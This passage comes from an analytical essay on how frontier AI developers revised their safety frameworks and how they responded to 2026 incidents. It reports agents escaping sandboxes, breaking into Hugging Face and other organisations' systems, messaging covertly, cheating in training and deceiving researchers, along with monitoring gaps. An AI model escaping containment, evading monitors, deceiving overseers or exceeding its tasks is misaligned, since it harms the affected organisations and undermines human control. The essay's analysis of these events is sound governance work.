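Outside these situations, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing, but it does not promise to. Its promise therefore does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or cannot prove that it is careful. This is probably the most likely situation, given how close together the leading American companies are. A commitment would also matter most here, because a company with a large lead gives up little by waiting, and a company whose rivals have all adopted strong safeguards loses little by matching them.

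Anthropic's promise in the second situation is close to how a player should behave in an assurance game. But it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one competitor that is optimistic, or that keeps its safety work secret, is enough to release Anthropic from the promise.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Tests had been too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold, so crossings had not persuaded other companies or governments to act. Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND had judged its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have made ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to meet, but thought this would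 defeat their purpose.

Anthropic also justified rewriting its commitment with its earlier argument for staying at the frontier. It feared that careless rivals would set the pace while a careful developer paused, but conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the unconditional promise before any rival had forced it to choose between keeping that promise and staying at the frontier.

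Reactions were divided. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. GovAI welcomed the new public risk reports, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the change among reasons to doubt the company. His list, as given in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also includes a second, weaker framework that Anthropic wrote for regulators, which has no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Amodei answered with a list of costly choices Anthropic had made, including aggressive filtering of questions about biology.

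Anthropic could always revise the policy, so the old pledge was a weak commitment device from the start. Defenders can point out that earlier versions included a warning that the company might revise it if other developers did not make similar commitments. Under the current rules, the chief executive and one other officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust set up to look after the company's mission.

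### A threshold redefined three times

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set the threshold for automated AI research at AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the productivity of researchers or doubling the rate at which AI improves. In April 2026 Anthropic chose the second meaning, which is harder to meet because twice the research effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

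The policy gives an example of what doubling means. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and need only a third as much of it for the same result, the overall gain is ninefold. At double that rate, they would make two years' progress in one, a gain of about 81-fold.

In July Anthropic settled another ambiguity. If a chip shortage, for example, would have halved the pace of progress, AI could double that reduced pace and only bring progress back to normal. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress gives less reason to expect an acceleration. It acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

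Both clarifications are defensible, and both make the threshold harder to reach. The July one took effect on the 8th. The evaluator METR later reviewed the models Anthropic had on 15 July, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR has some stake in such policies, because it was developing the idea, under its earlier name ARC Evals, when Anthropic wrote its first policy.

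On 5 November METR also published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that study, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

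Anthropic reached a similar view within days. At the start of November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told them that it had done so, based on what it expected of future models rather than what current ones had done. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a document dated 9 November had said, with some uncertainty, that the newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the company's whole research programme.

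This admission counts against the most cynical reading of the earlier redefinitions. A company that moved the threshold only to avoid reaching it would have kept arguing that it had not reached it. But two things made the admission easier than it would have been a year earlier. Anthropic made it in a filing for a sale of shares, where misleading investors can be illegal, so securities law may partly explain the admission. Crossing the threshold also now obliges the company to do less than under the 2025 policy, which barred it from going on to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Now it plans extensive monitoring of its own development work, tests of its models' behaviour and outside review of its risk reports, while its promise to delay still depends on its competitors. The six-week delay in November was voluntary, and Anthropic chose its length.

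Competition also limited what outsiders could check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but said they protected commercial secrets and served safety, because a faster race would make the risks worse. He may be right about the risks, but a rival that wanted proof of Anthropic's restraint before slowing down would not find it in the public version.

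### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, December 2023) was more rigid than its current one. OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in several areas, before and after applying safeguards. It would deploy a model only if it rated medium or lower with the safeguards in place, and continue developing one only if it rated high or lower.

The April 2025 revision replaced these ratings with a judgement about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Models with High capability need such safeguards before release, and those with Critical capability also need them during development. OpenAI also added a provision that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It would first confirm that the risks had really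 changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's later one because it applies only after a rival has released something, whereas Anthropic's promise lapses if it has no lead, even if no rival has done anything reckless. But the requirement about overall risk may be less strict than it appears. Once a terrorist can get help from a rival's unprotected model, weakening OpenAI's safeguards adds little to the total danger. A second crossing added little danger for the same reason in the worked example with two developers. If every developer adopted the clause and used it, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least protective developer.

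OpenAI's models were near a threshold when it wrote the clause. Three months later, before it had conclusive evidence of the danger, the company treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution and switched on the corresponding safeguards, which were costly. Anthropic had done much the same two months earlier. So for biological weapons, both companies acted as the self-interest theory predicts, at a time when the safeguards were affordable and both were adopting them.

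OpenAI made other changes in April 2025 that had less to do with thresholds its models were close to reaching. It stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk (Goldman and Kahn 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The 2023 version had rated this risk as critical if a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi, the blogger quoted earlier as thezvi, found this explanation unconvincing (*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). The new framework dealt better with the danger of a misaligned model working inside the company, which the old one had covered in a single sentence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online review, praised this but objected that OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework was not "much of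 a commitment".

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was doing so because models were reaching or approaching the critical thresholds it had imagined in a document dating mostly from 2023. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before, and its unreleased model Astra seemed close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI denied that it was simply reacting to the attack.

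This time the changes that came with the announcement were stricter. OpenAI introduced safeguards earlier in development and monitored more of it, which required about 20% more computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The day before the announcement, the Financial Times had reported that the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained, according to an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

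On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first model with Critical cyber capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company prepared to release it with stronger safeguards (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). The 2023 rules might also have allowed the release, but only if the model's risk was rated medium after safeguards.

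By mid-November the rewrite had produced new procedures but apparently no published replacement for the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes reviews that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and then to the public. It also describes safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and training the most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI acknowledges that the requirements slow its releases. It is hard to judge how firm they are without the final text, especially without knowing whether it keeps the clause about rivals.

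### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind added a similar condition to its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, two months before OpenAI did. That version recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, because they protect society only if everyone uses them, and states that Google's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar protocols. Within about a year, all three companies most often described as leaders had made some of their promises conditional on what rivals did.

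OpenAI had removed persuasion from its safety framework, but the next version of Google's, in September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Google faced the same competition, which suggests that OpenAI's decision reflected a disagreement about what counts as a severe risk more than competitive pressure.

Meta published its framework just before the Seoul deadline and promised to stop developing any model whose critical risk it could not reduce. But it defined that risk by whether the model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe. That definition lets a developer proceed with a dangerous model once a competitor's model offers the same help, even without a separate clause about competitors. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and published the finished version in August 2025, after missing a date it had set itself.

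The companies mostly did the easy part of what they promised in Seoul, which was to publish safety frameworks. They have been less faithful to their promise not to build systems they cannot make safe. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy departs from that promise most clearly, because the company now explicitly declines to guarantee that it will meet this standard when its rivals don't.

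In July and December 2025, a panel of experts graded developers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. No company got more than a C+ overall, or more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The institute is also a campaigning organization, and its grades measure how good a company's practices are, not whether the company kept its commitments. METR's reviews come closer to an audit of a company's own promises, but they cover only one threshold at one developer.

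### What learning explains

Developers usually defend their revisions as learning, and Anthropic has called its policy a "living document" from early on. The main revisions at Anthropic and OpenAI compare as follows:

| Revision | Before | After | How near the threshold was | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Autonomy threshold triggers ASL-3 | It triggers more testing | Not reached | Such abilities did not need ASL-3 |
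| OpenAI, April 2025 | Limits apply whatever rivals do | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Three months before the first High rating in biology | A rival's release could change the risks |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers most insiders | It excludes all sophisticated insiders | ASL-3 applied the same month | Theft by insiders adds little to the risk |
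| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Promised delay depends on competitors | Two weeks after Anthropic found the research threshold hard to rule out | Vague tests, slow governments, careless rivals |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Unclear whether AI must speed up progress overall | It must | A week before the models that METR thought might have crossed | To detect runaway self-improvement |
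| OpenAI, August 2026 | Framework mostly from 2023 | More monitoring and earlier safeguards, text still in revision | Astra close to Critical | Models were reaching the thresholds |

One test of the defence is whether a developer with no competitors would have made the same change after learning the same facts. It probably would have for the autonomy checkpoint and the longer testing interval. It would also have wanted a clearer definition of accelerating research, though perhaps not one that was harder to meet with each revision. OpenAI's tightening in August passes the test easily, since monitoring that requires 20% more computing puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage.

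The clauses about rivals fail this test by their own terms, and so does much of version 3.0. A lone developer that found its tests too ambiguous could have used a wider safety margin, and one that found the necessary security impossible could have waited until it was possible. Going ahead without that security makes sense only if somebody else would go ahead anyway.

Much of what Anthropic learned before February 2026 was about how governments and competitors would behave. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade them to act together, but they had not done so. In the terms of an assurance game, it had become less confident that others would cooperate, so it revised its promise. A developer can make such a change without bad faith or greed. One that sincerely believes pausing alone would make the world less safe will abandon an unconditional red line as readily as one that fears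 losing customers.

The frameworks have still constrained developers to some extent where the safeguards were not too burdensome. In October 2026, Anthropic completed an automated method for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, a goal from its new safety roadmap, almost three months early (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). The company describes its roadmap goals as public targets, not hard commitments. California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish frameworks. This makes weakened promises visible, but a developer can still comply by publishing a weaker framework.

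## The incidents and pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers found that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, which none of the developers wanted. Their actions before and after the break-ins test the shared-interest claim more directly than their written safety frameworks, which record what they intend to do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept the agents off the internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face. By 13 July they had run their own code on dozens of its servers, taken full control of one, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Nobody had told the agents to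 attack Hugging Face. They were looking for ways to pass the test, but the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent messaging other agents and reaching the internet, neither of which the company had permitted. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff rebuilt it and testing resumed, but the people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and was told they were already void. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

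OpenAI already had software that checks a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on much of its training and internal coding, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be generous, because the company has since improved the software with the benefit of hindsight.

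Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, as they explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. *AI agents are going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that about 700 took part in the cyber evaluation behind the attack. OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at that week, according to *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026), so their assignment left out the warnings in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself.

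### Breaches elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. On 23 July, the first day of the search, it found signs that Claude had reached the internet, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a malicious program that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

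Anthropic's explanation changed over the following weeks. On 30 July it considered the break-ins closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. An environment run by Irregular, a testing company, was mistakenly connected to the internet, although Claude's instructions said it was not. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. A developer that wants to hold back a dangerous model cannot do so if its tests miss the danger.

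Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems and changed them, and Google has also acknowledged an incident. Tom's Guide reported that both companies blamed misconfigured test environments. Irregular had also run Meta's test, and OpenAI reported a separate breach during Irregular's tests. At least three competing developers had relied on the same contractor, so its mistakes could defeat the precautions of several companies.

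OpenAI kept finding more cases as it reviewed its agents' behaviour, and by early October it had alerted more than 100 organisations (Reuters, *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*, 2026). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's agents had entered the national health data portal without authorisation in June, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü (*Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that heavy downloading by the agents had contributed to a partial outage in May (Cybernews, *Wikimedia uncovers unauthorized activity by OpenAI's AI agents across its platforms*).

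OpenAI's disclosures depended partly on how it classified an event. It announced its role in the Hugging Face attack within a day of discovering it. But according to SiliconANGLE, it regarded its agents' activity on public wikis as another example of a kind of misalignment it had already described in its research. OpenAI acknowledged that the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour. METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, and it wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

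### Wanting to hold and being able to

In the earlier models, a developer that chooses to stay behind a red line succeeds in doing so. OpenAI certainly did not want its agents to attack anyone, since they also broke into its own network. The attack happened because the company lacked control over the agents and, for weeks, did not understand what they were doing. A shared interest in avoiding an outcome cannot make up for a lack of control or understanding.

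The attack on Hugging Face came close to crossing a red line that the IDAIS scientists had proposed in 2024, which would prohibit systems able to carry out a seriously costly cyberattack on their own. The only doubt is whether the damage was large enough to qualify. But a treaty that only repeated this prohibition would probably not have prevented the attack. Breaking into other people's computers was already a crime in the United States, and the law did not deter anyone at OpenAI because nobody there had decided to do it.

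A rule could have changed the decisions that people made. OpenAI chose to run the tests without its monitoring software and to resume them after the crash. Anthropic relied on a contractor's environment without checking that it was sealed. If a red line had required developers to monitor every test in which a model could use tools, and to stop as soon as an agent reached the internet without permission, OpenAI would have had to stop in late May, more than six weeks before the attack.

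OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. Staff should pause the activity if the monitoring software raises its most serious alert and they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A developer that thought accidents unlikely would be tempted to monitor less to save computing power. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so the incident is not clear evidence that competition made it careless.

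The right rule is also easier to write after the accident. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, but still overlooked evaluations. A regulator that copied the best practice of early 2026 might have overlooked them too. A broader rule could require developers to show before each test that the agents cannot get out, which would avoid having to list every precaution. But OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about.

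The companies' reactions were more encouraging than the grim trigger strategy in repeated games would suggest. Anthropic praised OpenAI for reporting its accident and treated it as a reason to look for accidents of its own, rather than as a breach to punish.

### What the developers stopped

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI shut down a service used in training and later paused *reinforcement learning* on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, while smaller runs continued.

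OpenAI slowed work on Astra, which was not involved in the attack, for a separate reason. On 7 August, it said its tests could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government that it would delay the release (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

Anthropic briefly halted its internal cyber evaluations and stopped external ones for longer. It also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some of those parts were still on hold at the end of August.

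In September, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI announced a second training pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites (Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026)). Before restarting, it had agents try to break out of its improved sandboxes, then fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

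OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report). It released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an improved Astra.

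The table also includes the delay Anthropic announced in November. "None known" in the last column means that no rival is known to have paused in response or over the same period.

| Developer and step | Trigger | Scope | Length | Known cost | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, evaluations, from 23 July | Signs that Claude had reached the internet | All cyber evaluations | Brief for internal tests, under six weeks for external ones | No figure | OpenAI also halted tests |
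| Anthropic, training, summer | The same incidents | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | No figure | OpenAI paused at about the same time |
| OpenAI, training, summer | Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | "Great cost and delays" from the security work as a whole | Anthropic paused at about the same time |
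| OpenAI, largest planned run | Hugging Face attack and evidence about Astra | One large reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Included in the above | Anthropic's training pause overlapped |
| OpenAI, Astra, from 7 August | Cyber capability tests | Parts of development, and release | Under four weeks to release | Astra-class computing fell 59% in a week, mostly offset by other work | Anthropic's training pause overlapped |
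| OpenAI, training, from 25 September | A research model's internet access | Training of the most capable models | About a week | No figure | None known |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | Failed internal tests | One release | Permanent, with a replacement on 17 November | Lost sales, no figure | None known |
| Anthropic, next model, November | Announced in the month it declared its AI research threshold met | Start of training | At least six weeks | More than 100 extra staff moved to safety projects | None known |

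The summer pauses overlapped, but the companies did not coordinate them. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too.

### Releasing Astra

OpenAI rated Astra at its Critical level for cyber capability on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)).

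When OpenAI released Astra, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with a wider programme for defenders to follow. OpenAI applied stricter refusals to accounts it considered risky, and monitors could stop a task if the agent seemed to be exceeding its authority. The company accepted that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

OpenAI's tests gave some support for releasing Astra. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported that Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems, while the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56% of the time. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. But OpenAI ran these tests itself on a product it was about to sell, and Anthropic's own checks had missed serious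 misalignment in its models.

Astra's release complied with OpenAI's own framework because the company judged its safeguards sufficient. A red line against releasing any model with Critical cyber capability would have blocked the release, and nothing in OpenAI's conduct suggests it would have observed such a ban voluntarily.

### How much the pauses prove

Most of the pauses followed an accident or a worrying test, and most lasted one to several weeks. A company has ordinary reasons to stop after an accident. OpenAI's agents had compromised its own research cluster, so repairing its defences protected its property, and further break-ins could have brought lawsuits. OpenAI also decided when the repairs were good enough. In late October, METR and Redwood reported that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of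 an agent's actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

Outside pressure makes the developers' motives harder to judge. Lawmakers were urging them to slow down, and both OpenAI and Anthropic needed investors' confidence. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November, and Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public. The companies may have paused because they feared a catastrophe, a new law or damage to their reputations, and the pauses would look the same in each case.

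Still, no law required these companies to stop, and Trump had said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". OpenAI slowed Astra before it had harmed anyone. In September, three days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI paused training and gave up a nearly finished product while competing fiercely for business customers. A company that cared only about staying ahead would have had reasons not to do either.

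Anthropic had also delayed its own work before the summer's incidents became public. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after finding signs that the model was learning to cheat. In April it stopped all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for about a month and repaired more than a tenth of the environments. These steps are hard to explain as a response to public pressure, though they probably also improved the product, since customers do not want a model that cheats. Outsiders know about them only because Anthropic described them in August.

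Developers might avoid large accidents by stopping to repair their systems after every small one. This is a serious argument for relying on their self-interest, but it holds only if small accidents come first and somebody notices them. OpenAI overlooked signs for weeks, and two of the organisations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

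Even on the generous reading, the pauses are not examples of a self-enforcing agreement, because no developer is known to have made its pause depend on a rival's. If anything, they fit the view that red lines are redundant. Developers held back for a few weeks over a danger they could see, whatever their competitors did, so a red line requiring the same delay would have added little. Nobody has yet tested whether they would hold back for a year while a rival caught up. Anthropic distinguishes one company's caution from slowing the whole field, which it thinks requires coordination that outsiders can verify.

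The companies also gave each other little basis for such coordination. Anthropic revealed its training pause only after most of the work had resumed. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so a rival that had stopped because it thought OpenAI was still paused could have lost three weeks.

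## Why developers ask for limits imposed from outside

In 2026 the leading developers paused on their own and also asked, repeatedly and sometimes together, for limits that someone else would enforce. If the requests were sincere, the developers who made them did not think red lines were redundant.

### Asking to be bound

The economist Thomas Schelling explained why people might sensibly want to lose an option. In a 1973 article he discussed ice hockey players, most of whom played without helmets although they knew the danger. One player admitted that he didn't wear a helmet because the others didn't, and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. A helmet rule is a *commitment device*, an arrangement by which a party makes it hard or impossible for itself to backslide later. The rule appeals to a player only if it also binds his opponents.

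In the worked example with two developers, both would want such a rule. If each would lose 20 in a catastrophe, both cross the red line and each can expect 2.6. A rule that reliably deterred crossing would give each of them 6. But if the rule bound only one developer, the other would still cross, and the developer it bound would get 0. A developer can therefore campaign for a limit on both and refuse to adopt it alone without contradicting itself.

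If the loss is 50, a developer that expects its rival to cross gains even more from a rule, which raises its payoff from −1 to 6, while one that already trusts its rival gains nothing. If the loss is 200, both hold back whatever happens, so neither has a reason to ask for a rule. Mark Zuckerberg described this last case when he argued against coordination in September.

### From the July letter to the White House Accord

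The statement *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July, drew more than 1,100 signatures, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior figures at Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Thinking Machines. They warned that leading companies might be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. They also acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked the US government only to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, not to slow anyone yet.

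Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind already agreed that outsiders should test the most capable models before release, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the same month. The requests went further in September. On 6 September, Pachocki called for coordinated limits in his essay *An Alien Mind*, days after OpenAI had launched Astra with confident claims about its alignment. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, Mink observed that the plan needed specifics. Three days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules.

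Amodei's first essay, published on 12 September, proposed three steps. Anthropic committed on its own to the first, embedded evaluators. The second, common standards and limits on the pace of development among companies in democratic countries, required other companies to take part and, in some forms, required the government. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him as writing that the best method was to regulate every leading US company, because regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

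The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, was much weaker than this. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The companies promised four layers of checks:

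- controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, during training as well as after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

Under one clause, which comes close to a red line, the companies are to ensure that their models do not hack or enter computer systems "in unintended ways". But the accord has no penalties, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that it creates no common auditor or standard testing method. The accord also does not limit how fast or how far anyone may develop AI, so a company could comply fully and still race its competitors.

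The signatories left open the possibility of turning these steps into law later. Their text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), starts with each company's responsibility for its own technology, so Zuckerberg could sign it without changing his mind about coordination. A company that backslides on the accord risks only its reputation.

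### A limit measured in perplexity

Pachocki returned to the subject on 22 November with a proposal that developers agree on common limits, based partly on a measure called *perplexity*. A language model works through text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each position it gives every possible next token a probability. To score a model, researchers take a text of N tokens and record the probabilities p₁ to p_N that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. They then calculate

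log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Perplexity is e raised to this power. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, which is the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely answers. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

The log-perplexity scores OpenAI published with the proposal fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and have since fallen below 0.8, according to kv.by's *OpenAI призывает индустрию к единым стандартам оценки и контроля ИИ*. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula, the typical probability of the correct token has risen from about 37% to about 45%. Over the course of this numerically small improvement, the models went from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and results on open mathematical problems, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's chief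 scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Nobody could predict the score at which each ability would appear. Pachocki expects the next transformation at around 0.68 to 0.7.

Under his proposal, developers would promise not to pass a common limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a better replacement for today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning. Developers would also check each other's safety claims. Altman endorsed the idea and called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in some time.

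Pachocki did not set the first limit or a date for it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he did not settle how to measure the milestone or who would verify it. Without these details, a promise doesn't yet prohibit anything.

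He was frank about the measure's weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* lists. Companies test their models on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, smaller improvements will correspond to larger gains in ability. Perplexity also doesn't reflect most of what happens after *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its score.

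This last weakness could make the limit ineffective, because a developer could stop at the agreed perplexity score and keep making its model more dangerous through reinforcement learning, much as OpenAI's researchers moved to other models when the company restricted Astra. Pachocki would add "other measurements" to perplexity, and the limit would depend heavily on them. Still, a breach of an agreed number would be easier to recognise than a breach of a promise to be careful.

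No rival developer is known to have accepted OpenAI's proposal. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove accuracy, and that Microsoft's AI chief says the companies' scores are not directly comparable.

In his second essay, published eight days after Pachocki's, Amodei makes a similar proposal but would put a qualified government agency in charge. The agency would set capability thresholds and block the training or release of models that passed them without matching improvements in safety. He gives no values for the thresholds either, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* noted. He also wants regulators to be able to stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, and he wants the rules to be mandatory because a single company that ignored them could endanger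 the public.

### Who else gains from a rule

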